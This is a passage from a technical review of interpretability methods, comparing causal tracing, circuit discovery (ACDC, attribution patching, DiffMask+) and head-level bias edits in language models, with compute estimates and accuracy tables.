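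A layer's causal tracing effect barely predicted how well edits there worked, which is evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

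These percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

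Causal tracing was most useful for choosing which layer to edit on a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to its input. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the tracing results.

Their explanation is that every layer adds to the same running total, the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have added. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. Causal tracing may correctly identify those layers, but they aren't necessarily the best ones to edit.

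This doesn't directly contradict the CrowS-Pairs result, because the two studies ran different tests and a method can fail one and pass the other. Hase and colleagues tested whether differences between individual facts predict the best layer for each, while Chintam and colleagues tested whether one fixed set of heads beats a random set on average.

### Later tests of the same question

Part of the problem may be that causal tracing is unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for exploring how models store facts, describes tracing the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts, which pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. If the traced layer depends this much on the wording, it can hardly predict where an edit will work.

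Averaging over many facts gives a better guide. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and trial edits pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last word of the subject, as they do in ordinary language models. The best layers for editing overlapped with those found by tracing but did not exactly match them, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying out edits.

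Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem is what most methods measure. Causal tracing and activation patching score a component by its effect on the output, which favours the late components that extract a fact and put it into words. The fact itself may be stored earlier, in MLPs that look up information about the subject.

They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts such as which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where the probes became much better at predicting the sport. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give a different sport, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching.

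Editing the components that output-based methods found often did no better than editing the whole model. After edits to the lookup MLPs, the old answer was less likely to return when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, or retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half.

If gender bias works the same way, the heads in Chintam and colleagues' lists belong to the extraction stage. Retraining them might change the information that reaches the end of "The nurse said that", while the MLPs at "nurse" still associate nurses with women. The bias could then reappear in a sentence that uses other heads. This would fit the weak results on WinoBias, but nobody has tested this explanation on these heads.

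Limiting the training to located layers sometimes works very well. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) fine-tuned AI agents on an overseer's corrections, either in the usual way or only in the layers that causal tests had singled out. For a Qwen model, the restricted version was better with all three random seeds. It failed in other model families, where some models collapsed and another lost behaviour it should have kept. The paper's two rules for predicting where the method would work were both wrong.

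### A successful edit is weak evidence too

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit does not always confirm that the location was right. Readers could easily take the CrowS-Pairs result as such confirmation.

Wang and Veitch started from an earlier experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads. That experiment used the heads whose outputs best let a probe separate true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch repeated it with random sets of 16 heads, which did much worse than the selected heads and often had no noticeable effect.

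They suspected that the added vector was a poor edit, so they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They fine-tuned a small change to the weights that read those heads' outputs, rewarding the model for preferring true answers. With this stronger edit, editing either the selected heads or the random ones worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads.

Wang and Veitch edited 24 random heads one at a time and found five where the edit worked as well as fine-tuning all of the heads. None of the five had scored highly on the probe. Truthfulness can't be located in each of five separate heads, so a successful edit at one of them is little evidence of where the model represents truthfulness.

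Their heads came from a probe, which does not test causes, so the result doesn't show that causal methods pick heads no better than chance. But it does suggest that the random heads in the fine-tuning table might have caught up on CrowS-Pairs with a stronger edit. Fine-tuning on BUG is a weak edit because it trains the model to predict text and rewards fairness only indirectly.

### What a search over heads leaves out

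Mediation analysis and DiffMask+ could select only attention heads because they were not applied to any other components. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) also examined MLPs and reached a different conclusion about where gender bias is located. It studied LLaMA, a family of Meta models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

Their measure separates stereotype from fact. Human annotators had rated each profession on two scales from −1 (female) to 1 (male), one for its stereotype and one for its definition. A lifeguard scores 0.6 for stereotype and 0 for definition, while an actress is female by definition. The researchers then fitted the model's pronoun preference to both ratings:

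$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she})=a_s x_s+a_f x_f+b$$

Here x_s is the stereotype rating and x_f is the factual rating, so a_s measures how strongly the model follows stereotypes and a_f measures how strongly it follows facts. The constant b is the model's general preference for "he".

The researchers ran causal tracing with noise on the profession and calculated these numbers for each restored component. In the 7B model, the MLPs that stood out were those in layers 0 to 5 at the profession and those in layers 18 to 25 at the last position. The effects of attention were spread over more layers and positions. They take this to mean that attention mostly passes on bias that comes from the MLPs.

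Heads are still needed to move the profession's gender to the last position, but MLPs can create the association beforehand and strengthen it afterwards. A search limited to heads misses both stages.

Limisiewicz and colleagues then edited the MLPs in layers 21 to 29, using a projection that removes the directions most closely related to gendered pronouns. In the 7B model:

| Measure | Before | After |
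|---|---|---|
| Influence of stereotype (a_s) | 0.235 | −0.005 |
| Influence of factual gender (a_f) | 0.320 | 0.038 |
| WinoBias accuracy gap, stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical sentences | 40.3 points | 31.5 points |
| Preference for stereotypes on StereoSet (50% is neutral) | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Perplexity | 26.1 | 28.9 |

The influence of stereotypes on the pronoun disappeared, but so did nearly 90% of the influence of factual gender, even though the researchers had chosen the upper layers partly because these seemed to carry less factual information. The improvement was also much smaller on the two tests that did not use the researchers' own prompts, as it was for Chintam and colleagues on WinoBias.

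Adding MLPs to the search doesn't necessarily help. The full ACDC circuit in GPT-2 small includes MLPs, but retraining all of it left the CrowS-Pairs score at 0.58 and raised perplexity almost as much as retraining the whole model.

### Removing part of a head's output

Even if a method finds the right heads, researchers still have to decide what to do with them. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compares switching heads off with removing only the part of their output that responds to gender.

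Jahan's method, ROBIN, first ranks the heads with gradients. It runs the model on "he" and "she" versions of WinoBias sentences and measures how sensitive the pronoun's probability is to each head's attention weights. The score averages the size of this sensitivity over both versions instead of comparing them. A head that helps predict pronouns of any gender can therefore rank highly, so this criterion is looser than an indirect effect.

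For each of the top 20 heads, ROBIN then subtracts the "he" output from the "she" output across up to 400 sentence pairs and finds the four directions in which the two differ most. Write V for the matrix with these directions as its rows and x for the head's output. When the model runs on new text, the output becomes:

$$x'=x-V^{\top}Vx$$

A GPT-2 head's output has 64 dimensions, so 60 of them are unchanged. The table compares ROBIN with zeroing 20 heads chosen by average gradient. The gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns.

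| Model | Gap: original | Gap: heads zeroed | Gap: ROBIN | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: heads zeroed | Perplexity: ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71 | 96 | 76 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126 | 312 | 135 |
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |

ROBIN reduces the gap about as much as zeroing does on three of the four models, with much less damage to the model's predictions. The two conditions share at least 15 of their 20 heads, so the difference must come mainly from how the heads are changed. For the same reason, we can learn little from the experiment about whether the choice of heads matters. Jahan did not try the projection on random heads.

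The gap is a doubtful measure of bias. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 10%, and an intervention halves both. The gap falls from 20 points to 10, although "he" is still three times as likely as "she". Any intervention that makes both pronouns less likely in this way will appear to reduce bias. This may partly explain why zeroing heads in DistilGPT-2 gives the smallest gap and by far the worst perplexity.

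Jahan also used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that the method may have specialised to that dataset. On StereoSet, a separate test of stereotypes, the scores of GPT-2 small, DistilGPT-2 and BERT all moved slightly further from neutral.

### When a broken model looks fair

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how badly these problems can mislead. It audits a related method that compares how strongly each head contributes to fair and unfair answers, then zeroes the heads that stand out only in the unfair ones. Each question calls for a choice between groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines.

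The method's description was ambiguous, so Alam tried two versions on each of two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the four sets of heads did not reduce the share of unfair answers. The fourth seemed to reduce it by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the model's replies had become impossible to classify.

The experiment could detect an effect. When Alam zeroed the opposite set of heads, those that stand out only in fair answers, 21 refusals across the two models turned into stereotyped choices and no answers changed the other way.

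Alam also zeroed ten random sets of heads for each model, matched to the selected heads by layer. Qwen gave unfair answers 76% of the time with all its heads in place. With random heads zeroed, the figure ranged from 64% to 100%, excluding one set that broke the model. A researcher who tried only one random set could have concluded that the selected heads were unusually good, unusually bad or no different.

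Fine-tuning disrupts a model less than zeroing does, so the range for Chintam and colleagues' random heads is probably narrower. But they describe only one random set of ten heads, and the most important difference, on CrowS-Pairs, is three sentence pairs in a hundred.

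## What each method costs to run

Chintam and colleagues report "huge differences" in how much computation the three methods need. They call circuit discovery inefficient and DiffMask+ very efficient, but give no running times.

Counting how many times each method runs the model still gives a rough comparison. The counts below are estimates based on the published settings, not figures from the study. They assume that each method uses all 5,083 prompts, saves the activations from the clean and counterfactual runs, and computes every patched run from start to finish.

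### Counting model runs

Top-k mediation needs a clean run, a counterfactual run and 144 patched runs for each prompt. Greedy selection of ten heads needs 1,395 patched runs instead of 144. DiffMask+ goes through the dataset 200 times, and each time it needs a forward pass with the mask applied and a backward pass. ACDC needs one run per edge.

The last column counts a backward pass as two forward passes, the usual rule of thumb for training.

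| Method | Work per prompt | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k mediation | 146 runs | 742,000 |
| DiffMask+ | 2 runs, then 200 forward and backward passes | 3.1 million |
| Greedy selection of ten heads | 1,397 runs | 7.1 million |
| ACDC, 32,923 edges | 32,923 runs | 167 million |

ACDC needs about 225 times as much computation as top-k mediation, but its total of 167 million is an upper limit because it skips the edges into any component it has already cut off. The total also depends on the number of prompts, which Chintam and colleagues don't report. With 100 prompts, the number Conmy and colleagues used for Greater-Than, it would be 3.3 million, about the same as for DiffMask+.

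The efficiency of DiffMask+ is less clear. Chintam and colleagues present it as an alternative to greedy selection, which needs 2.3 times as much computation as DiffMask+. But their own mediation analysis used top-k selection, which needs only a quarter as much as DiffMask+. Mediation analysis therefore probably needed the least computation of the three methods they ran.

### When learning a mask becomes cheaper

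With N components, top-k mediation takes N + 2 forward passes per prompt, while DiffMask+ takes the equivalent of 602 however many masks it trains. The two methods therefore need the same compute at 600 components. Mediation needs less for GPT-2 small and medium, which have 144 and 384 heads, and DiffMask+ needs less for GPT-2 large, which has 720. Compared with greedy selection of ten heads, DiffMask+ needs less compute from about 65 components.

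Masking's advantage is much larger for neurons. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLPs, so testing each one separately would take about 61 times as much computation as training a mask.

The break-even point is approximate. DiffMask+ doesn't update the model's weights, so it doesn't need their gradients, and its backward pass could take about as much compute as a forward pass. That would lower the break-even point to about 400 components. But a mask with more entries may need more training, which would raise it.

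Top-k mediation and DiffMask+ could probably both use far less data. Edge Pruning's 3,000 training steps use 96,000 prompts in total, counting repeats. If DiffMask+ needed only that many, it would take about 300,000 forward passes, less than half as many as top-k mediation on the whole dataset. But mediation on 100 prompts would take only 14,600. Chintam and colleagues don't test whether either method would select the same heads with less data.

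### Why ACDC slows down so quickly

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of runs it needs is proportional to the number of edges. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of components, since each component can take input from every earlier one. GPT-2 XL has about eight times as many heads as GPT-2 small but 67 times as many edges. Each run also takes about 13 times as much compute, because the model has 13 times as many parameters. Going from GPT-2 small to XL therefore multiplies the compute needed by about 110 for mediation and about 870 for ACDC.

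ACDC can be fairly quick on small problems. In Conmy and colleagues' work, it took eight minutes on an A100 GPU to find a nine-head circuit for indirect objects, using 50 prompts and the coarser graph. Some runs that kept more than 10% of the edges took several hours, probably because ACDC removes fewer components in such runs and so has more edges left to test.

At the rate Bhaskar and colleagues measured with the finer graph and a faster GPU, ACDC would need about six days for all 5,083 profession prompts, or somewhat less because these prompts are shorter than the ones they timed. Running ACDC on GPT-2 XL with 200 prompts would take about six months.

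### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses the gradient to estimate the result of each patched run instead of performing it.

Write a for a component's output on the clean prompt, ã for its output on the counterfactual one, and M for the output measure, such as the logit difference between "she" and "he". Activation patching measures M(ã) − M(a), with everything else in the model left to respond as usual. If M were a straight line, this change would equal the slope times the distance moved:

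$$M(\tilde a)-M(a)\approx(\tilde a-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Suppose a head outputs just two numbers, which are 2 and 1 after "The nurse said that" and 0 and 1.5 after "The man said that". The gradient is 0.3 for the first number and −0.2 for the second. The estimate is (−2 × 0.3) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.7, so swapping this head should lower the logit difference by about 0.7.

A clean run gives every activation a, a counterfactual run gives every ã, and one backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient. Scoring all the components therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whether there are 144 or a million. Conmy and colleagues had already used this formula as a baseline for ACDC, except that they took the absolute value for each prompt before averaging.

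Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the idea to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Their version, edge attribution patching or EAP, relies on the fact that each component's input is a sum. If component u feeds component v, swapping u's contribution changes v's input x_v by exactly ũ − u, so the score is:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(\tilde u-u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

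The same three passes supply both factors for every edge. What remains is one multiplication of two vectors per edge, which is very cheap.

For the 5,083 profession prompts, this comes to about 20,000 forward passes. Top-k mediation needs 36 times as many and scores only the heads. With methods as fast as EAP, checking a circuit takes much longer than finding it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, timed EAP at 1.6 seconds for all of GPT-2 small's edges and 100 prompts. Testing how faithful the resulting circuits were at ten sizes took another 12 to 24 minutes.

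### Where the straight line fails

A transformer's response to a swap is often far from linear. For example, suppose an early head helps a later one attend to "nurse". In the clean run, the later head gives "nurse" 99% of its attention and another word the remaining 1%. Swapping the early head lowers the pre-softmax score for "nurse" by 6, which cuts the word's share to 20%.

The true change is therefore −0.79. But the later head's softmax is almost flat at 99%, with a slope of about 0.01, so the straight-line estimate is only −0.06. Attribution patching relies on this estimate and would rank the early head far too low.

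Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the clean and counterfactual values. In the example, five evenly spaced points give −0.80, which is almost exactly right.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this to edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their method, EAP-IG, moves the whole model gradually from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients along the way. With five steps, it needs five forward and backward passes instead of one, regardless of the model's size. Zhang and Wang timed EAP-IG at 4.9 seconds and EAP at 1.6.

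EAP-IG also works when the metric is KL divergence from the clean run, whereas plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Before anything has been swapped, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero in every direction. EAP-IG measures slopes partway to the counterfactual prompt, where they are no longer zero.

EAP-IG estimates something slightly different from activation patching. It moves all the components together, so each score also reflects changes in the others. Isolating each head's effect would mean repeating the process with only one head moving at a time. Zhang and Wang estimate that, with ten points per head, this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass and gives its exact effect, so there is little reason to do this.

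### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the straight-line estimate and add a term for how the slope changes. With δ for the difference ã − a, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M, the corrected estimate is:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx\delta\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Calculating all of H would take a great deal of compute, but the formula uses only the product Hδ. Taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ and differentiating the result gives this product, with one extra backward pass. For large swaps, Zhang and Wang divide the path into steps and apply the correction at each one. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

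For the attention example above, the four estimates are:

| Method | Estimated change in attention to "nurse" |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.06 |
| One second-order correction | −0.23 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −0.80 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.82 |
| True change | −0.79 |

Earlier attempts to fix attribution patching focused on the nonlinearity at the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises downstream, as the rest of the network responds to the patch. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

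They then compared the estimates with real patching. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients here move one head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
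| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow to run |

The correction usually helps, but on Pythia-410M a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even the best estimates were about 40% off.

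The error of uncorrected attribution patching also depends on the size of the swap. In GPT-2 small, the median error was 5% for heads, 33% for MLP neurons patched before their activation function and 42% for the whole residual stream. The uncorrected estimate may well be accurate enough for a first ranking of heads.

Attribution patching can still miss an important head. Head 4.11 is an early part of the indirect-object circuit that copies information from each word to the next. Real patching ranks it 7th among GPT-2 small's heads, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th, which would keep it in a search limited to the top 20 heads.

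Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign for such cases, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. For head 4.11 this ratio is 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

The suggestion to correct only the flagged components doesn't save time, because the ratio used to flag them includes the correction, which must therefore be computed for every component first. Flagging saves work only if the flagged components then get a method that needs more compute, such as the five-step version or real patching.

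The correction also saves compute only if it covers many components at once, because patching a head directly takes less than running separate backward passes for it. Zhang and Wang describe computing the correction for all components together in two backward passes. A combined calculation also includes interactions between components, which the single-component formula omits.

### Splitting activations instead of swapping them

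*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that splits a head's output into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, then follows both through the later layers without using patched runs or gradients. The irrelevant part is the head's average output over a set of corrupted prompts, and the relevant part is the head's output minus that average.

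Each kind of layer has a rule for splitting its output into a relevant and an irrelevant part that add up to the true value. A linear layer processes the two parts separately and divides its constant term between them in proportion to their size. Attention is harder to split because it multiplies a query by a key, and each may contain both parts. Hsu and colleagues count only the product of the query's relevant part and the key's relevant part as relevant.

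The algorithm builds a circuit by finding the heads most relevant to the model's output, then the heads most relevant to those, and so on. As it goes, it drops any head whose removal improves the circuit's score. It stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or no longer improves.

One head's relevance to another is the size of the relevant part at the target head divided by the size of the irrelevant part. This ratio ignores whether a head helps or hurts performance, so the method can find components that work against the task. On the indirect object identification task, the first round found both negative name mover heads, which ACDC tends to miss.

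Hsu and colleagues compared running times on an A100 GPU for three tasks: identifying indirect objects, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation. Their method took seconds, about as long as EAP, while ACDC often took hours.

This is a smaller advance than it sounds. By Hsu and colleagues' own analysis, each split takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and their algorithm needs one split for every head it considers. With 144 heads and the 25 prompts they used for indirect objects, a round takes the equivalent of at most 3,600 forward passes. Top-k mediation on 25 prompts would take about as many and should also finish in seconds. They say they ran ACDC on heads too, but a search over so few heads shouldn't take hours, so their version probably still tested edges.

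They also describe the method as free of approximation. The relevant and irrelevant parts always add up exactly to the total, but the relevant part is not the same as the effect that patching would measure. Suppose a key has a relevant part of 1 and an irrelevant part of 2, and a query has a relevant part of 1 and an irrelevant part of 3. The attention score is 3 × 4 = 12, of which the method counts 1 × 1 = 1 as relevant. Removing the relevant parts would leave 2 × 3 = 6, so patching would measure a change of 6.

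The method can also treat the same attention head at different positions as separate units, which would take ACDC far too long. Its best circuit for identifying indirect objects used only 0.4% of these units.

### Screening first, searching second

A cheap method can also shorten the search for an expensive one. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, use EAP to discard the edges that look least important, then run Edge Pruning on the rest. They tested this on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, removing about 94% of the edges in total:

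| Method | Time | Logit difference | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | 3.13 | not reported |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 seconds | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 1,579 seconds | 3.42 | 0.188 |

Screening first and then running Edge Pruning took 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone and found a circuit of about the same quality. The screening takes only seconds, so saving much more time would require a faster Edge Pruning stage.

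The first cut has to be lenient. When EAP did all the pruning, it lost some of the heads that stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. These heads work together, and each scores low by itself. With a low threshold, all four passed the screening, and Edge Pruning then kept them. Gu and colleagues tested only one task on one model and did not tune the threshold, so it is unclear how low it must be for other tasks and models.

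*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same strategy to speed up path patching, the procedure behind the first hand-traced circuits. Even when automated, path patching has to patch every earlier head again for each head it adds to the circuit, which becomes slow in a large model.

Their screening borrows from methods for shrinking models. The original method scores each head by its weights and activations, which favours heads that are active on any text. Andersen and colleagues add a version that uses the difference between the activations on clean and corrupted prompts:

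$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_{\text{clean}}-X_{\text{corrupted}}\rVert_2$$

Here W is a weight matrix and X is its input. Heads that behave the same way on both prompts score close to zero. Some circuits also need these heads, so Andersen and colleagues keep every head that either version selects. This selection removes 56% of the heads on average before path patching begins.

Across four models and five tasks, path patching with screening took 60% to 93% less time, but it often found different circuits. Performance here is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit restores.

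| Model and task | Heads without screening | Heads with screening | Share of original heads found | Performance without screening | Performance with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gendered pronouns | 5 | 5 | 80% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 21 | 19 | 86% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 8 | 18 | 88% | 79.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-2 large, gendered pronouns | 73 | 23 | 34% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
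| GPT-2 large, indirect object | 193 | 92 | 48% | 92.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gendered pronouns | 25 | 33 | 44% | 86.8% | 60.8% |

The screening worked best on GPT-2 small, where the full search is feasible without it. On GPT-2 large, it sometimes did well. For pronouns, the resulting circuit was less than a third of the original's size and performed slightly better. But for indirect objects, the circuit lost more than half of the original heads and a quarter of the performance.

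Some of these losses are unavoidable, because path patching can't find a head that the screening has removed. But the screening for pronouns in GPT-2 small kept all five original heads, and the search that followed still missed one. The rule for including a head may partly explain the miss. A head's effect must exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations, and the average and standard deviation are calculated over the heads still in the search. Removing dozens of heads that have almost no effect raises the average and usually the standard deviation too, so a borderline head that passed in the full model can fail after the screening.

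## What the methods recover when the circuit is known

Researchers test the methods on models whose circuits they already know, or believe they know, because two methods can agree either when both are right or when both make the same mistake.

### Two heads that do the same job

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with two attention heads and an MLP to show a weakness of their own algorithm. The heads write the numbers x and y, and the MLP combines them as an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either head writes 1:

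$$\text{output}=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. On the test prompt, each head outputs 1, and removing a head sets its output to 0.

| x | y | 1 − x − y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1. Top-k mediation would therefore give both heads an indirect effect of zero, although the output depends entirely on them. The gradient for each head is also zero, because ReLU is flat at −1.

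Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on this model along with two older pruning methods they had adapted. One of these, subnetwork probing, learns a mask over components. The original version also trained a probe, to find a small part of a model that still contained some linguistic property. They dropped the probe and trained the mask to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while removing as many components as possible.

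The other method, head importance scoring, works like attribution patching but ignores the sign of each component's estimated effect and averages its size over the prompts. It can stand in for mediation analysis here, so the three methods roughly represent the three families.

None of the methods found both heads. ACDC deleted the first head it tested, which made the second one necessary, so it kept the second. The mask also kept one head, along with several components that play no part. The gradient score kept neither head.

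For ACDC and the mask, this is partly because they search for the smallest faithful circuit. One head is enough to reproduce the output, so they should drop the other. DiffMask+ searches for heads whose replacement changes the output, and here the output changes only when both are replaced. Integrated gradients would also find both. As the two heads rise together from 0 to 1, the output's slope with respect to each is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each head scores 0.5.

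### Scoring the methods against published circuits

Conmy and colleagues then compared the three methods with the circuits that researchers had traced by hand for the indirect-object, Greater-Than and Python documentation tasks. For every edge in the model, they checked whether the method kept it and whether it belonged to the published circuit. The true-positive rate is the share of the published circuit's edges that a method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps.

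Loosening the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one rate against the other for many thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. If a method ranks the edges, the AUC is the probability that it ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it.

ACDC and the mask return a separate circuit for each setting instead of a ranking, so the curve has gaps. Conmy and colleagues filled the gaps by assuming the worst case between neighbouring points. A method that produces only a few distinct circuits can therefore score below 0.5 without being worse than guessing.

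These are the AUCs with counterfactual activations as replacements and KL divergence as the measure:

| Task | Unit | ACDC | Learned mask | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | edges | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | edges | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Python documentation | edges | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Indirect object | components | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| Greater-Than | components | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
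| Python documentation | components | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |

ACDC comes first in every row. The edge rows favour it somewhat because the other two methods select components, and Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two selected components as selected, even if that edge carries nothing useful. Scoring components instead removes this advantage, and ACDC still leads.

A method with an AUC of 0.87 can still return more wrong edges than right ones. The published indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges, and nearly 32,000 others lie outside it. If a method wrongly keeps 5% of these, it adds about 1,600 edges, more than the whole circuit contains.

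### How the ranking reverses

The methods' ranking depends on settings that have little to do with the methods themselves. The next table again uses edges, but changes either the measure or the replacement values. The task's own measure is logit difference for the indirect-object task and probability difference for Greater-Than.

| Task | Measure | Replacement | ACDC | Learned mask | Gradient score |
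|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | task's own | counterfactual | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Indirect object | KL divergence | zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Greater-Than | task's own | counterfactual | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | zeros | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |

On the indirect-object task, the gradient score ranks first under either change. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC falls to last place, probably in part because it deletes the negative name movers, which belong to the published circuit.

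The Greater-Than result with probability difference is more surprising. ACDC scored 0.461 over the whole range of thresholds, but in its best-known run, which used the same measure at a single threshold, all 68 of the edges it kept were in the published circuit. A single well-chosen run can therefore make a method look much more accurate than it is across thresholds.

Some of the gradient score's figures may be unreliable. As with plain EAP, KL divergence should give every component a score of zero, so it is unclear what the KL rows measure. On Greater-Than and Python documentation, the gradient score's AUCs with zeros match those with counterfactual values to three decimal places. The two versions multiply the gradient by different quantities, so the researchers may have reused one set of scores.

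Chintam and colleagues compared lists of heads and ran ACDC on the probability difference. The nearest equivalent here is to score components with the task's own measure. Under that setup, the mask comes first on all three tasks but leads ACDC by only 0.003 to 0.045, which gives little reason to trust either method's list of heads over the other's.

### Why a hand-drawn circuit is an imperfect standard

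Researchers who identify circuits by hand include some edges that don't matter and miss others that do. The published indirect-object circuit has a KL divergence of 0.44 from GPT-2 small. Its logit difference is 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model, so something outside the circuit contributes to the behaviour.

The Python documentation circuit is a better example of the problem. The researchers who identified it had included heads 0.2 and 0.4, which turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts. They had left out head 1.0 at first and added it later to improve performance. ACDC found head 1.0 and left out the two irrelevant heads.

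ACDC's highest AUC, 0.982, comes from matching this circuit, which does not even do the task on its own.

### Compiled programs and scrambled networks

Researchers can get a reliable answer by writing the program themselves. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so they know exactly which edges the program needs. Conmy and colleagues used two such models, one that reverses a list and one that gives the proportion of x's up to each position, so that "a, x, b, x" becomes 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

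ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it used counterfactual values instead, its AUC against the same reference circuits was 0.679 for the proportion model and 0.200 for the reversal model.

Miller and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the reference circuit. In the proportion model, one edge from the input to an attention head carries only token positions. These are the same for all prompts of the same length, so replacing the edge's value with one from a counterfactual prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can do without the edge. If the value is replaced with zero instead, the position information is lost and the edge becomes necessary.

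Conmy and colleagues' reference circuits included edges that were unnecessary under the counterfactual values they used to test the methods. Miller and colleagues corrected the circuits to match those values. They also modified the mask and the gradient score to select edges directly. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

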